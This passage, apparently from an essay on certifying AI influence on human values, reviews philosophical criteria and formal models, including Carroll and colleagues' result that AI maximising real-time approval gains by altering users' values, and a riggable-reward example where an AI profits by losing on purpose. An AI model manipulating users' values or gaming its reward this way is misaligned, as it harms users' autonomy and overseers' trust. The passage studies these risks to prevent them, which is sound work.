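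Khader's test has the advantage that an issuer could partly try it out. Viktor could spend a year in a halfway house where he made his own decisions, and then say whether he still loved obedience. If he no longer did, the halfway house would have changed his values too, and someone would have to explain why that change counts as a recovery rather than another adaptation to his surroundings. Khader can answer that the halfway house is better for Viktor, but that answer relies on a view of what a good life involves, not only on how his values came about.

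### Self-determination

In the essay series *The Value Change Problem*, Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes of values nor prevent legitimate ones. The workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* makes the same argument and predicts that both risks will grow as AI systems become more advanced and more widely used.

Ammann judges the legitimacy of a value change by how it came about, not by whether the new values are good. Her main criterion is self-determination, meaning how far the person directed the process and could slow, stop or redirect it. She imagines three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something and keeps listening until he hears it. Elsa joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. Finley watches one jazz video after another because a recommender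 system keeps suggesting them. Ammann considers Daniel's change legitimate and Elsa's illegitimate, and finds elements of both in Finley's. Nobody coerced Finley, but commercial interests shaped the recommendations, which may also have exploited compulsive habits.

By this criterion, Ines's change looks legitimate, since she could argue back, choose other courses or leave. Viktor could do none of these things. Tom could have stopped using the AI on any evening, but he had no reason to, because he did not know it was affecting his priorities. The freedom to leave protects people only from influences they know about. A process guarantee based on self-determination would therefore have to require disclosure as well as the freedom to leave.

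Requiring that people can always stop would also rule out some changes that most people accept. Becoming a parent is a standard example of a change in values, but a new parent cannot halt the process once the child has arrived. Perhaps it is enough that she could have stopped before the point of no return. Ammann accepts that her criterion will sometimes forbid good results. It would forbid pressing a button that made everyone oppose war, unless the people affected had a proper say. She thinks giving up on legitimacy would risk much worse results.

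Freely choosing each step does not make the overall change acceptable either. In a puzzle popular among writers on AI alignment, someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% more willing to commit murder. He could do a lot of good with the money, so he accepts. The pill makes him slightly less reluctant to take the next one, and after enough pills he is a murderer, although he chose to take every pill. An issuer who assessed each change separately would find nothing wrong.

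The other risk Ammann describes, blocking legitimate change, is easier to overlook because nothing seems to happen. She takes it seriously partly because of John Stuart Mill's argument that people have often been wrong about what matters, so they should keep the freedom to change their minds. An AI system that kept Ines's values as they were when she was eighteen would take that freedom from her, even if she never complained.

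This could happen through what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value collapse. When people express a value as a number, they pay more attention to what the number covers and less to everything else, so they become less likely to notice that it leaves something out. Students who care about their grades may neglect curiosity or wisdom, which grades capture badly. Ammann expects AI to strengthen this effect. A human recruiter might realise from an unusual candidate that the firm needs something it had not thought to ask for. An AI that scores applications against fixed criteria would pass over that candidate, and the firm would not learn that its criteria were incomplete.

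A certificate of stable values could have the same effect. If an issuer tested AI systems by their influence on Schwartz's ten values, developers would have a reason to protect scores on those ten and ignore anything the questionnaire left out. They would also have a reason to make their systems avoid serious conversations about religion or politics with people like Ines, since these might change her scores. Measurement makes it possible to compare cases, and Ammann doesn't oppose it. But an issuer would have to check regularly for changes that its own measure could not detect.

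### What people would want if they knew more

A thirsty man reaches for a glass of bleach because he thinks it is water. In a sense, he does not want to drink it. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* uses this example to introduce theories that define a person's good by what an idealised version of her would want. What the idealised version would want for herself may not suit the actual person, because their needs differ. Someone going to the cinema should look up when the film starts, but her all-knowing counterpart has no reason to. In 1986 Peter Railton therefore defined a person's good as "what he would want himself to want" if he knew everything relevant about himself and his circumstances and made no mistakes in reasoning. By this criterion, a change of values is acceptable if the person's ideal advisor would recommend it.

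Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed something similar for humanity as a whole. A powerful AI would work out what people would wish for if they knew more, could think faster, had become who they hope to be, and had matured together for longer. He also described three ways the answer could be unreliable. Spread means that the extrapolation could go in many directions. Muddle means that a person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone rejects a banana if given one and complains if not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

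Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the whole approach is unworkable, partly because of the difficulty of comparing very different lives. He thinks that some lives can be judged only from experience, and that living one may make a person unable to judge another fairly. The advisor would then have to live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But someone who remembers a thousand lives sees each differently from a person who has lived only one, and the process might drive the advisor mad. After experiencing near perfection, she might also conclude that her ordinary self would be better off dead.

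Norlin (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, reviews an article of the same name by Connie Rosati, who doubts that a fully informed advisor is possible. Rosati argues that to appreciate both a life of sympathy for others and a life of complete insensitivity, the advisor would have to be so adaptable that she had no personality from which to prefer either. She also argues that a person might not care what the advisor wants. For example, a man who lacks empathy may not care that an empathetic version of himself would advise kindness. Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that such an advisor is hard to imagine. He adds that her objections do not apply to theories that require a person to know as much as she is capable of knowing, rather than everything.

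The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that people who learn the same things in a different order may end up with different values. In an invented example, a woman who rates loyalty to her family at 5 out of 10 will read a persuasive novel about selfishness and nurse her dying father. The novel lowers her rating by 3 points, but only if the rating is below 6, because a more loyal reader would find the book repellent. Nursing raises it by 3, but only if it is at least 4, because a less loyal daughter would find the work a burden. If she reads the novel first, her rating ends at 2, but if she nurses her father first, it ends at 8. She has the same experiences either way, and we cannot tell from them which order was right.

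Ines's case has this structure. A well-informed Ines might have stayed traditional if she had spent three years with her church's best scholars before university. Viktor's ideal advisor could develop from the man who entered prison or from the man who loves it now, and someone has to choose which. The obvious fact Tom is missing is that the AI favoured his work. Telling him would be a short step, and his reaction would be useful evidence. Predicting what he would want after years of reflection would probably require an AI system, whose own bias could affect the answer.

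Defenders of idealisation have two good replies. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* suggests simulating many versions of a person, who would vote and bargain like a parliament. No single advisor would have to live every life, which avoids the problems of memory and madness that Sobel raises. This proposal does not clearly remove the danger that the versions would despise the person they advise, and someone would still have to choose which versions to include. *Against utilitarianism*, which outlines Sobel's argument, replies that it works only if the advisor must never make a mistake. An issuer of certificates could tolerate some error, as makers of scales do.

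A scale has a margin of error because the object on it has a weight that does not depend on the reading. *Against utilitarianism* also quotes the philosopher David Enoch, who makes a similar point about watches. People have reason to keep a watch in good order because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, nobody would have a reason to change the battery. Similarly, if a person's values depend only on her own attitudes, it is unclear why her attitudes after ideal reflection should count for more than those she has now. An issuer might answer that the person wants to be better informed, which is true of many people but may not be true of Viktor.

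Idealisation is more useful for ruling changes out than for approving them. Carlsmith notes that his possible idealised selves may disagree about a great deal, but hardly any of them would devote their lives to eating bricks. Yudkowsky wanted uncertain extrapolations to have more power to prevent things than to bring them about, and wanted the AI to stop rather than guess when the extrapolations were too chaotic. He also warned people who want to help a friend not to extrapolate beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because people are too fond of interfering for someone else's good. An issuer following this advice could object to a change if nearly every informed version of a person would reject it and the actual person would too once she heard the facts. That might protect Tom, but it would leave many disputed changes undecided.

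### If there are moral facts, and if there are none

Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks about them. If they are correct, a change of values can be an improvement in the same way that replacing a false belief with a true one is. Whether the change to Ines's values was progress or a mistake would depend on whether self-direction really matters more than tradition. If only the result counts, Tom's case would depend on how much achievement really matters, and the AI's hidden tilt would be irrelevant. A realist can avoid that conclusion by holding that covert influence is itself wrong.

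Moral realism holds that there are moral facts, but it gives an issuer no way to measure a change of values against them. Realists disagree about what the facts are, so a realist issuer could attest only that a change fits a named standard, and add that she believes the standard is true. An anti-realist, who denies that there are such facts, could attest that the change fits the same standard and say whose standard it is. The two certificates would be almost identical. Both would resemble ordinary certificates, just as a lift inspector certifies that a lift meets a stated requirement without having to settle what safety really is.

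Realists and anti-realists differ over cases where everyone in a society accepts the same standard. A realist can say that the standard may still be wrong, as standards that permitted slavery were. An anti-realist has to explain in some other way how the whole society could be mistaken, and usually appeals to some form of idealisation, with the difficulties that brings. But the realist can't tell from inside a society whether its standard is wrong.

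Evolutionary debunking arguments make the realist's position harder to defend. According to these arguments, natural selection shaped people's values without tracking moral truth, so people's confidence in those values is unjustified. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, compare this to learning that someone once gave you a pill to make you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief might still be true, but you have lost your reason for holding it. Local versions of the argument apply to particular values, such as the wish for retribution or the preference for one's own species, while global versions apply to all of morality. If a global argument succeeded, a realist issuer would have no justified standard for certifying anything.

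Dale and Saad doubt that we can completely escape the problem by denying that moral facts are independent of attitudes. This denial seems to work because evolution would then have helped to create the moral facts instead of hiding them. But suppose that morality consists of whatever people would believe after full reflection, and that someone who thinks wasting food is always wrong would drop that belief on learning how evolution produced it. The debunking argument then counts against her belief even on this view. The claim that morality depends on attitudes may also be open to debunking, since evolution shaped the minds that find it plausible.

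If Tom discovered that an AI had shifted his priorities, the discovery would work like a local debunking argument. He would have reason to doubt his new ranking, because the AI's warmth had nothing to do with how important his career was. But his old ranking came from his parents, his friends and natural selection, and he may have no better evidence that those influences led him to a correct ranking. Learning where a value came from can therefore justify reconsidering it without justifying a return to the earlier value. An AI that restored his old priorities as soon as it detected the change would skip this reconsideration.

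Dale and Saad advise erring toward AI systems that change their values too little in response to such arguments. A wrong response could make almost any powerful and otherwise safe AI dangerous, while a correct one would not make an otherwise dangerous AI safe. They add that people must be able to correct the system later. The advice is sensible for a machine that could do irreversible harm, but it applies less well to people, because the victims of a bad standard suffer for as long as a society keeps it. An issuer could still adopt a weaker version by refusing to rewrite its standard in response to a single clever argument.

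### When the criteria change too

Suppose an issuer adopts self-determination as its criterion in 2027, with wide public support. By 2047, many people have grown up with AI companions and care more about contentment, so the issuer changes its criterion to match. The way these people's views changed might be unacceptable under the old criterion but acceptable under the new one. To choose between the two, the issuer needs a further standard, but that standard also comes from people whose values were shaped by their past, and the issuer would have to ask whether they were shaped in an acceptable way.

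Every criterion discussed so far leads to this regress. Ines learned at university to value independent thought, and university was good for her by that standard but not by her father's, which is faithfulness. Asking what people would want after ideal reflection raises the question of which kind of reflection is ideal. Carlsmith compares this to holding a vote on the best way to vote. Later approval does not help, because a skilled brainwasher would secure that too. Even a moral realist must rely on her present judgement about which methods lead to moral truth.

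An issuer may be able to avoid picking a standard arbitrarily by starting with an imperfect one and correcting it gradually. The best argument for this comes from the philosopher Otto Neurath, who compared people seeking knowledge to sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea and can replace any plank while standing on the others. Scientists improved thermometers in much this way. They had no perfect thermometer, so they compared imperfect ones, looked for the causes of disagreement, and sometimes corrected the theory behind the instruments.

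An issuer could repair its criteria in the same way. Suppose it begins with the rule that an AI may influence people's values if they consent, then finds that users click "agree" without reading. It can see the fault without an ultimate theory of legitimacy, because it already accepts that people should know what is affecting them. It then requires users to be able to explain the influence in their own words. Later, a user like Viktor explains it perfectly but consents because he loves to obey, so the issuer also checks that users are able to refuse. Each repair relies on standards that the issuer isn't questioning at the time but may question later.

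This answers the claim that judging value change is hopeless without a foundation, but it does not show that the repairs will lead everyone to the same values. Thermometers gradually came to agree because there was a temperature to measure, and there may be nothing comparable for values. Yudkowsky allowed for this in his own proposal, noting that different starting definitions might lead to different final ones, each acceptable by its own standards. Small repairs can also add up to something nobody would have accepted at the start, as in the Gandhi example. An issuer could catch some of this drift by comparing each new criterion with the original as well as with the one it replaces, and by asking people to justify the total change from the original.

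Piecemeal repair also depends on some standards staying independent of whatever is changing the others. Dale and Saad propose something similar for AI systems, a parliament of AIs with different moral outlooks that could act only with a high level of agreement. Because their outlooks would differ, an argument that misled one member would probably fail to persuade another. But members built from the same model might share a weakness, and so might human reviewers who had all grown up with the same AI tutor. If one system taught, advised and entertained nearly everyone, it could shift the standards for consent, manipulation and a good life at the same time, and reviewers would find that their criteria still agreed with one another. To detect such a shift, an issuer would need reviewers whom the system had not influenced, and the power to reopen its own earlier decisions when they objected.

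## Formal models: what an AI should aim at when the person changes

Training an AI system requires a target that a computer can score, so developers cannot wait for philosophers to agree on which changes of values are acceptable. They usually base this target on people's ratings or choices. An AI that can change those people can then raise its score without serving them any better. Formal models define this problem precisely and show what a developer has to assume to avoid it.

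### A decision process in which the person changes

The standard model of an AI's choices is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state and the AI takes an action, and together these determine the probability of each possible next state. A reward function, which stays the same throughout, scores each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total score over a set number of steps, called the horizon.

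Carroll and colleagues add the person's evaluative state, θ, which includes everything about her that affects how she would rate the AI's actions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can now change θ as well as the world. Since θ covers moods and beliefs as well as values, a change in θ need not be a change of values. A person in one state can also rate what the AI should do when she is in another. For example, she can say while sober how her assistant should treat her when she is drunk.

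In the main example, Bob can be in one of two evaluative states, and the AI can take one of two actions. Showing him conspiracy theories makes him a conspiracy theorist for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original outlook.

| Score per step | AI shows conspiracy theories | AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| By Bob's original values | −100 | 10 |
| By his altered values | 100 | −100 |

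Over three steps, doing nothing scores 30 by Bob's original values and −300 by his altered ones. Showing him conspiracy theories every time scores −300 and 300, respectively. Carroll and colleagues call a case like this normatively ambiguous, meaning no policy is best under every reachable θ. A θ is reachable if some policy of the AI could bring it about.

Suppose the AI maximises moment-by-moment approval, with Bob scoring each step by the values he holds at that step. The first exposure loses 100 points, because the original Bob scores it, and each later one earns 100 from the converted Bob. Over H steps, converting him earns 100H − 200 points and leaving him alone earns 10H. With a horizon of two steps the AI leaves him alone (20 points against 0), but with three it converts him (100 against 30).

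The original Bob could score conversion at −10,000 to show how bad he thinks it is, but the converted Bob could inflate his scores too, and neither would have a reason to stop. Adding up the scores of different selves also assumes that they use the same scale, a problem Pettigrew compared to mixing Celsius and Fahrenheit. In a second example from Carroll and colleagues, the original self gives inaction 5 points and influence 0, while the altered self gives inaction 25 and influence 20. Both selves want the AI to do nothing, but an AI that maximizes the total would influence the person anyway, because the altered self scores both options 20 points higher. Over three steps, influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 45 points, against 15 for inaction.

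### The same numbers with a kinder story

Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, but she doesn't want it to. After exercising, she is full of energy and wants the AI to nudge her whenever she is tired, although she knows she won't want it to then. Her scores are the same as Bob's, with nudges in place of conspiracy theories. Many people would approve of the trainer, as they would of a teacher whose reluctant pupil later loves the subject.

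Any rule that uses only the scores and the possible moves must treat Bob and Diana the same way. If the AI should leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, every such rule gets one of them wrong. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure may not be enough to identify the right behaviour, even if there is one.

An obvious objection is that the model leaves out whatever makes the two cases different, such as the falsehood of the conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues accept this, but doubt that developers could ever record every relevant fact. The objection is partly encouraging for certification, because an issuer who recorded whether the AI had lied could distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. But she would first have to decide that lies matter, and she couldn't learn that from the scores.

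### Why a longer horizon can reward influence

Carroll and colleagues measure influence on θ against a baseline in which the AI does nothing. They say a target creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy for that target influences the person. This definition includes influence that is only a side effect, so an issuer could apply it without showing that the AI intended to influence anyone.

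Their theorem covers simple cases with two evaluative states, no randomness, and no way back once the AI has altered the person. If the AI can get even slightly higher average approval in the long run by altering her, then over a long enough horizon every policy that maximises moment-by-moment approval will do so, because changing her loses approval only once, while the extra approval continues. If a change loses 1,000 points and then earns one extra point per conversation, the gains make up for the loss after 1,000 conversations, or under three years of daily use. Bob goes back to his old self when the AI stops, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover him, but the arithmetic is similar. The theorem shows what the best policy would be, but it doesn't show that a system in training would find it.

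Shortening the horizon is not a safe remedy. Although it rules out slow strategies, it also makes the system ignore delayed harms. A recommender that looks one step ahead will choose clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the user's trust later. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a longer horizon might let a system learn to addict its users.

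The incentive to influence people can also vary irregularly with the system's planning horizon. In one example that Carroll and colleagues constructed, influence is worthwhile only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so an issuer who tested the system at 5 and 20 steps would find nothing wrong. The horizon may also be hard to establish. A recommender might choose only the next video, but base that choice on how long it predicts the whole session will last. If its developer keeps retraining it on the results, it could end up behaving like a system that plans the whole session.

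Earlier work tried to remove the incentive from the way an AI learns its target. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) imagine a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Being a banker would earn her 10 points and being a doctor 1. If she knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor", she can choose her goal by choosing which parent to ask, and the learning process is "riggable". If her parents are certain to agree, asking either one only reveals a fact she cannot change, and the process is "uninfluenceable".

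A weaker condition, "unriggable", lies between these. Under it, the AI cannot shift the goal it expects to end up with. This is too weak. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an AI plays white or black at chess, and it normally earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to earn the point if its opponent wins instead. The chance that a white win will earn the point is still one half, so the process is unriggable, but the AI can now earn the point by losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

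The stronger condition works if there is a fact about what the person values that the AI cannot affect. When the person changes, a developer has to create such a fact by deciding which scores will count, for example those she gave on the day she first used the system.

### Eight possible targets

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of making that decision. In the table, R(θ, t) is the score the person in state θ would give the AI's action at step t, θ(t) is her actual state at that step, and H is the last step. The last two columns show what the AI would do.

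Bob and Diana have the same numbers, so they share a column. Derek, an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI could motivate him to. If he lived as a poet, he would become averse to being one.

| Target | What the AI maximises | Bob and Diana | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Sum of R(θ(t), t) | Influences them | Leaves him alone |
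| Final | Sum of R(θ(H), t) | Influences them | Makes him a poet, then stops at the last step |
| Initial | Sum of R(θ(0), t) | Leaves them alone | Makes him a poet |
| Natural-shift | Sum of R(θ, t), weighted by the probability that θ would be her state at step t without the AI | Leaves them alone | Makes him a poet |
| Constrained | Sum of R(θ(t), t), using only policies under which θ develops as it would without the AI | Leaves them alone | Leaves him alone |
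| Myopic | R(θ(t), t) for the present step only | Leaves them alone | Makes him a poet |
| Privileged | Sum of R(θ*, t), for one chosen state θ* | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* |
| Pareto-efficient unambiguous desirability | No sum: the AI needs a policy that every reachable θ rates at least as high as inaction, and that no other such policy improves on | Leaves them alone | Leaves him alone |

(The results for Bob and Diana assume that they start in their original states and that the horizon is at least three steps.)

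The real-time target is the one that leads the AI to convert Bob. Carroll and colleagues think this target comes closest to what recommender systems do when they learn to maximise engagement over time.

Judging everything by the final self gives the AI even more freedom to manipulate, although people often understand their lives better in retrospect. An AI with this target would convert Bob even with a horizon of one step. It would make Derek live as a poet, which he dislikes, and let him stop just before the end, so that when he looks back he has his old ambition again and approves. Ratings that people give a chatbot after reading its answer resemble this target, because the answer may already have changed their minds. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) distinguishes satisfying a preference that an AI induced from the flourishing that comes with an informed commitment,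 which the person endorses on reflection and can still revise. This distinction explains why the target fails.

Using the initial self's scores does not reliably remove the AI's reason to change the person. The AI leaves Bob alone only if he starts with his original outlook. If the developer first records his values when he is already a conspiracy theorist, the AI will keep him one, and will convert him again if he drifts away. Asking him again every year might not help, because he may repeat that he wants to stay as he is. This is a one-person version of the lag in the population model of Tomašev and colleagues. The AI also changes Derek. His young self's scores favour poetry, so the AI pushes him into a life that makes him a different person, a poet who gives each step −10.

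The natural-shift target allows for ordinary growing up, since it uses the scores the person would have given at each age without the AI. But Derek would have kept his ambition, so he still becomes an unhappy poet. The target also ignores selves the person could become only with the AI's help, such as someone cured of a phobia by a therapy chatbot.

Constraining the AI to leave θ exactly as it would have been prevents influence, but in most of the examples it also leaves the AI with nothing to do. A tutor under this constraint could not make a pupil more curious.

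A myopic AI cannot plan to change a person for later gain, but it can still change her by accident, as clickbait does. It is also less capable at tasks that take several steps.

The remaining option is to choose one privileged self and use its scores for everything. Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition is an example, since it relies on what people would want if they knew more. This target is sound if the chosen scores are right, but someone has to choose them, and the model doesn't specify how. Even a well-meant choice can push a person away from the self that the developer privileged, as it does with the ambitious Derek.

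### A policy that every self could accept

The last target in the table is the nearest thing to a certificate that all of a person's selves could sign. Its first condition, unambiguous desirability, requires that for every reachable θ,

expected total score of the policy by θ ≥ expected total score of inaction by θ

The second condition, Pareto efficiency, chooses among the policies that pass the first. It rules out any policy if another is better under some θ and no worse under the rest. Neither condition compares one self's points with another's, so the altered self in the second set of numbers could not gain an advantage by scoring everything 20 points higher. Carroll and colleagues note that the first condition generalises Pettigrew's test for nudges, which requires people to agree both before and after a nudge that it is beneficial.

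The target permits some influence. Suppose Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and every possible version of Taylor agrees that staying undecided is the worst outcome. The AI may then encourage either career. But because the target does not specify which, an AI whose maker took money from cookery schools could steer every user in Taylor's position to a cookery school and still comply.

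Inaction always passes, because it is at least as good as itself, and it may be the only policy that does. Any policy that ever shows Bob conspiracy theories scores worse than inaction by his original values. Diana's case has the same numbers, so the AI would leave her on her couch. Kanwal and Tran object that the target would probably recommend inaction in many real situations. Carroll and colleagues accept that the target is very conservative, and suggest that if only inaction passes, developers should ask whether to build the system.

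The rule may be even stricter than these examples suggest, because it gives a veto to every self the AI could produce, including those it never will. Suppose an AI tutor could teach a boy algebra, but could also turn him into someone who despises it. Even if the tutor never does so, the low score that this possible self would give the lessons is enough to block them. A more persuasive version of the tutor could produce more such selves, so lessons that used to pass might fail without having changed. An issuer could exclude selves that would arise only through manipulation, but would then need one of the philosophical criteria of legitimacy to identify them.

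In other ways the rule is too lenient. In another example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An AI can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and therefore drinks two. The scores he gives his days at the time then fall from −1 to −5. Yet Carroll and colleagues list frightening him as a policy that meets their strictest target. The calm Charlie likes the idea of drinking two units, and the anxious Charlie, who would be anxious either way, also prefers two to one. Each self compares the options with its own level of anxiety held fixed, so neither counts the harm of becoming anxious.

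### What the model leaves out

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their reward functions score actions and their results in the world, but not the move from one θ to another, and Charlie's case shows the effect of this limitation. People often have preferences about such moves. The young Russian nobleman cared about keeping his ideals as well as about the land, and someone may be willing to change her mind but object to anyone changing it without her knowledge. The model can represent these wishes only indirectly, through the scores a person gives to the AI's actions.

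The model also needs an action that counts as doing nothing. For a personal trainer this could be silence, but a social media feed always shows something. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the inactive option because a feed based on users' votes would show it by default, though they call this choice somewhat arbitrary. The choice matters a great deal because if an issuer treated a feed full of conspiracy theories as inaction, almost any other feed would look like an improvement to Bob's original self.

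Carroll and colleagues also assume that the developer knows every reachable θ, its scores, and how each action changes it. They argue, correctly, that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, because the conflict between selves remains even with perfect knowledge. But an issuer who wants to certify that a particular AI passes one of these tests needs that knowledge, and no one has it for a real person over several years. Researchers would have to estimate it from people who had already been through each change, and assume that others in the same state would react alike.

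Restricting the model to reachable states leaves out people's ideals. Someone may want to be judged by the patient, well-informed person she hopes to become but never will. Because the rule requires unanimous acceptance, including that person would add another veto.

Even a long list of possible states may also be out of date. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that AI changes what value words mean as well as how much people care about the things they refer to. Before machines wrote fluent text, few people had a view on how much it mattered whether a human had written a letter. A developer listing people's possible values then would have left this one out, and would not have discovered it by recording how often people changed their minds about the listed values.

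### Regulating the path instead

Kanwal and Tran propose regulating how a person's preferences develop, an approach they call Constructive Alignment. They think that AI systems will inevitably influence people and that developers should therefore govern that influence instead of trying to eliminate it. In their model, θ has four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity, and values. They track the person's beliefs separately. They also separate the AI's action from how it presents information and options, which designers control.

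The AI tries to improve the person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, but only through policies that meet conditions Kanwal and Tran call "meta-preferences".

| Condition | Formal requirement |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The conflict between the layers of θ, added up over time, stays below a set limit. Conflict in the distant future may count for less. |
| Reflective endorsement | The person's dissatisfaction with the whole path, judged from her state at the end, stays below a set limit. |
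| Bounded influence | Let Δ(t) be the distance between her expected preferences at step t with the AI and under a baseline policy. The sum of Δ(t) stays within a budget B, and Δ(t) never exceeds a cap δ. |
| Epistemic integrity | The expected factual error in beliefs that shape her preferences does not rise from one step to the next. |
| Empowerment | No formula. The less certain the AI is about her preferences, the more it should keep her options open. |

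This improves on scores alone because it distinguishes Bob's case from Diana's. If the conspiracy theories are false, showing them to Bob violates the condition on factual error, but nudging Diana to exercise doesn't have to give her any false beliefs.

The conditions work less well when no one is mistaken about a fact. Ines, the student from the religious family, went through years of conflict between her loyalties and her new ideas, so a strict limit on inner conflict might have kept her from university. A sect that removed all her doubts would easily meet that limit. Reflective endorsement, like the final target, relies on the self at the end of the path, so the prisoner Viktor would endorse his love of obedience. It also depends on when the person is asked, because someone may be content after one year and full of regret after five.

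Bounded influence is the most promising condition for an issuer because it does not depend on the person's approval. In the formulas, δ limits how far the person is from the baseline at each moment, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on the speed of change. She could therefore move the full distance in a single step and stay there. However, a cap on distance from the baseline also limits slow drift, which could add up to a large change if only each year's change were limited.

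A different problem with the budget B is that it adds up the distance at every step, so a change uses more of the budget the longer it lasts. With a budget of 200, a shift of 10 points that fades after 15 steps uses 150 and is allowed if the cap permits it, but a welcome shift of one point that lasts for life exceeds the budget after 200 steps. Averaging can also hide influence. If an AI is equally likely to make a person three points more religious or three points less, her expected position does not change, so the formula gives an influence of zero.

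Better formulas could fix these faults, but someone would still have to choose the numbers. Kanwal and Tran leave the limits, the distance measure and the baseline for others to decide, and say that these choices involve value judgements. They suggest that the right baseline may be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. They add that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing path involves addiction, discrimination or violence, so someone must first decide which paths are harmful.

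Their proposal therefore still requires a value judgement. Instead of judging which self is right, an issuer chooses a baseline and a few limits, which it can publish and others can dispute. Suppose an AI tutor raises the importance a pupil gives to self-direction by three points over a year, while a human tutor would have raised it by two and having no tutor would have left it unchanged. If the cap is two points above the baseline, the AI tutor fails when the baseline is no tutor and passes when it is a human tutor. Two honest issuers could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether to certify the AI tutor.

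## What a proof or audit can establish, and when it expires

After choosing a baseline and a set of limits, an issuer still has to show that a system stays within those limits. The most demanding way to do this is a mathematical proof. Software engineers can now prove properties of programs that they could only test a few years ago.

### What software proofs cover

Testing can show whether a program fails on the inputs tried, whereas a proof covers every permitted input. To prove that a program never reads past the end of a 100-item list, for example, one shows that it starts within the list and that no step can take it beyond item 100. A computer can then check each line of the proof.

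Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). They establish that test programs built from the libraries and compiled for RISC-V chips never crash on inputs of up to 64 megabytes. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a similar proof for a complete Linux program on the more widely used x86 chips.

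These guarantees are real but narrow. A library that never crashes can still give wrong answers, and the proofs do not cover larger inputs or other chips. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) points out that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification, and argues that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes deciding what to prove. Programmers broadly agree on what a memory error is, but people have no comparable agreement on what it means for an AI to leave them free to change their minds.

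### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed extending this approach from programs to an AI system's effects on the world. Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification if the world model is correct, or proves an upper limit on the probability that the AI violates the specification.

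A specification about values could require an outcome, such as that after a year's use, no more than three of the 45 pairs in a user's ranking differ from what they would have been without the system. To prove this, the verifier would need a world model that predicts how a person's values develop with and without the system, and nobody has one. The equations of Tomašev and colleagues have roughly the right form, but the numbers in them are assumptions, so a valid proof based on them could still be wrong about every actual user.

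Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, makes the same objection to the whole proposal. He argues that an accurate enough world model is a strong assumption in an open and changing environment. In one example, an AI helps a drug company improve a protein interaction, which is harmless as far as anyone knows. Later a new pathogen emerges that relies on a closely related interaction, so the same knowledge becomes dangerous. To predict this danger, the world model would have had to include a pathogen that did not yet exist.

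A specification about the process depends much less on the world model. It might require the system to label every paid recommendation, keep a record that the user can read, and send her nothing once she has switched it off. These are properties of software, so a verifier may be able to prove them without predicting anyone's values. A ban on deception would be harder to specify, because whether a true but one-sided answer deceives the user depends on what she already believes.

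### What no algorithm can decide

Some writers argue that mathematics rules out ever certifying a highly capable AI. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) bases much of its case on Rice's theorem, proved in 1953. According to the theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

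Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever send a threat. For any program P, write a new program that runs P in isolation and sends a threat if P finishes. The new program is harmless only if P runs forever, so the checker could tell whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do that for every program, so no such checker can exist.

Rice's theorem rules out a single checker for all programs. It is still possible to prove something about a particular program, as Claude did for the 123 libraries. The theorem also applies only to behaviour, so an algorithm can easily check whether a program has fewer than a million lines. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an algorithm can in principle decide whether one fixed, finite system is safe, though this could take impossibly long.

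A system with 300 yes-or-no inputs has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible combinations of them, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Good methods avoid trying them all, but Großmann cites a 2026 proof by Agarwal that checking an alignment property over all inputs is NP-hard even for simple neural networks, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that verifying an AI's safety is coNP-complete, which means that anyone can quickly confirm a failure once they have found one, but no known method can always quickly confirm that there are none.

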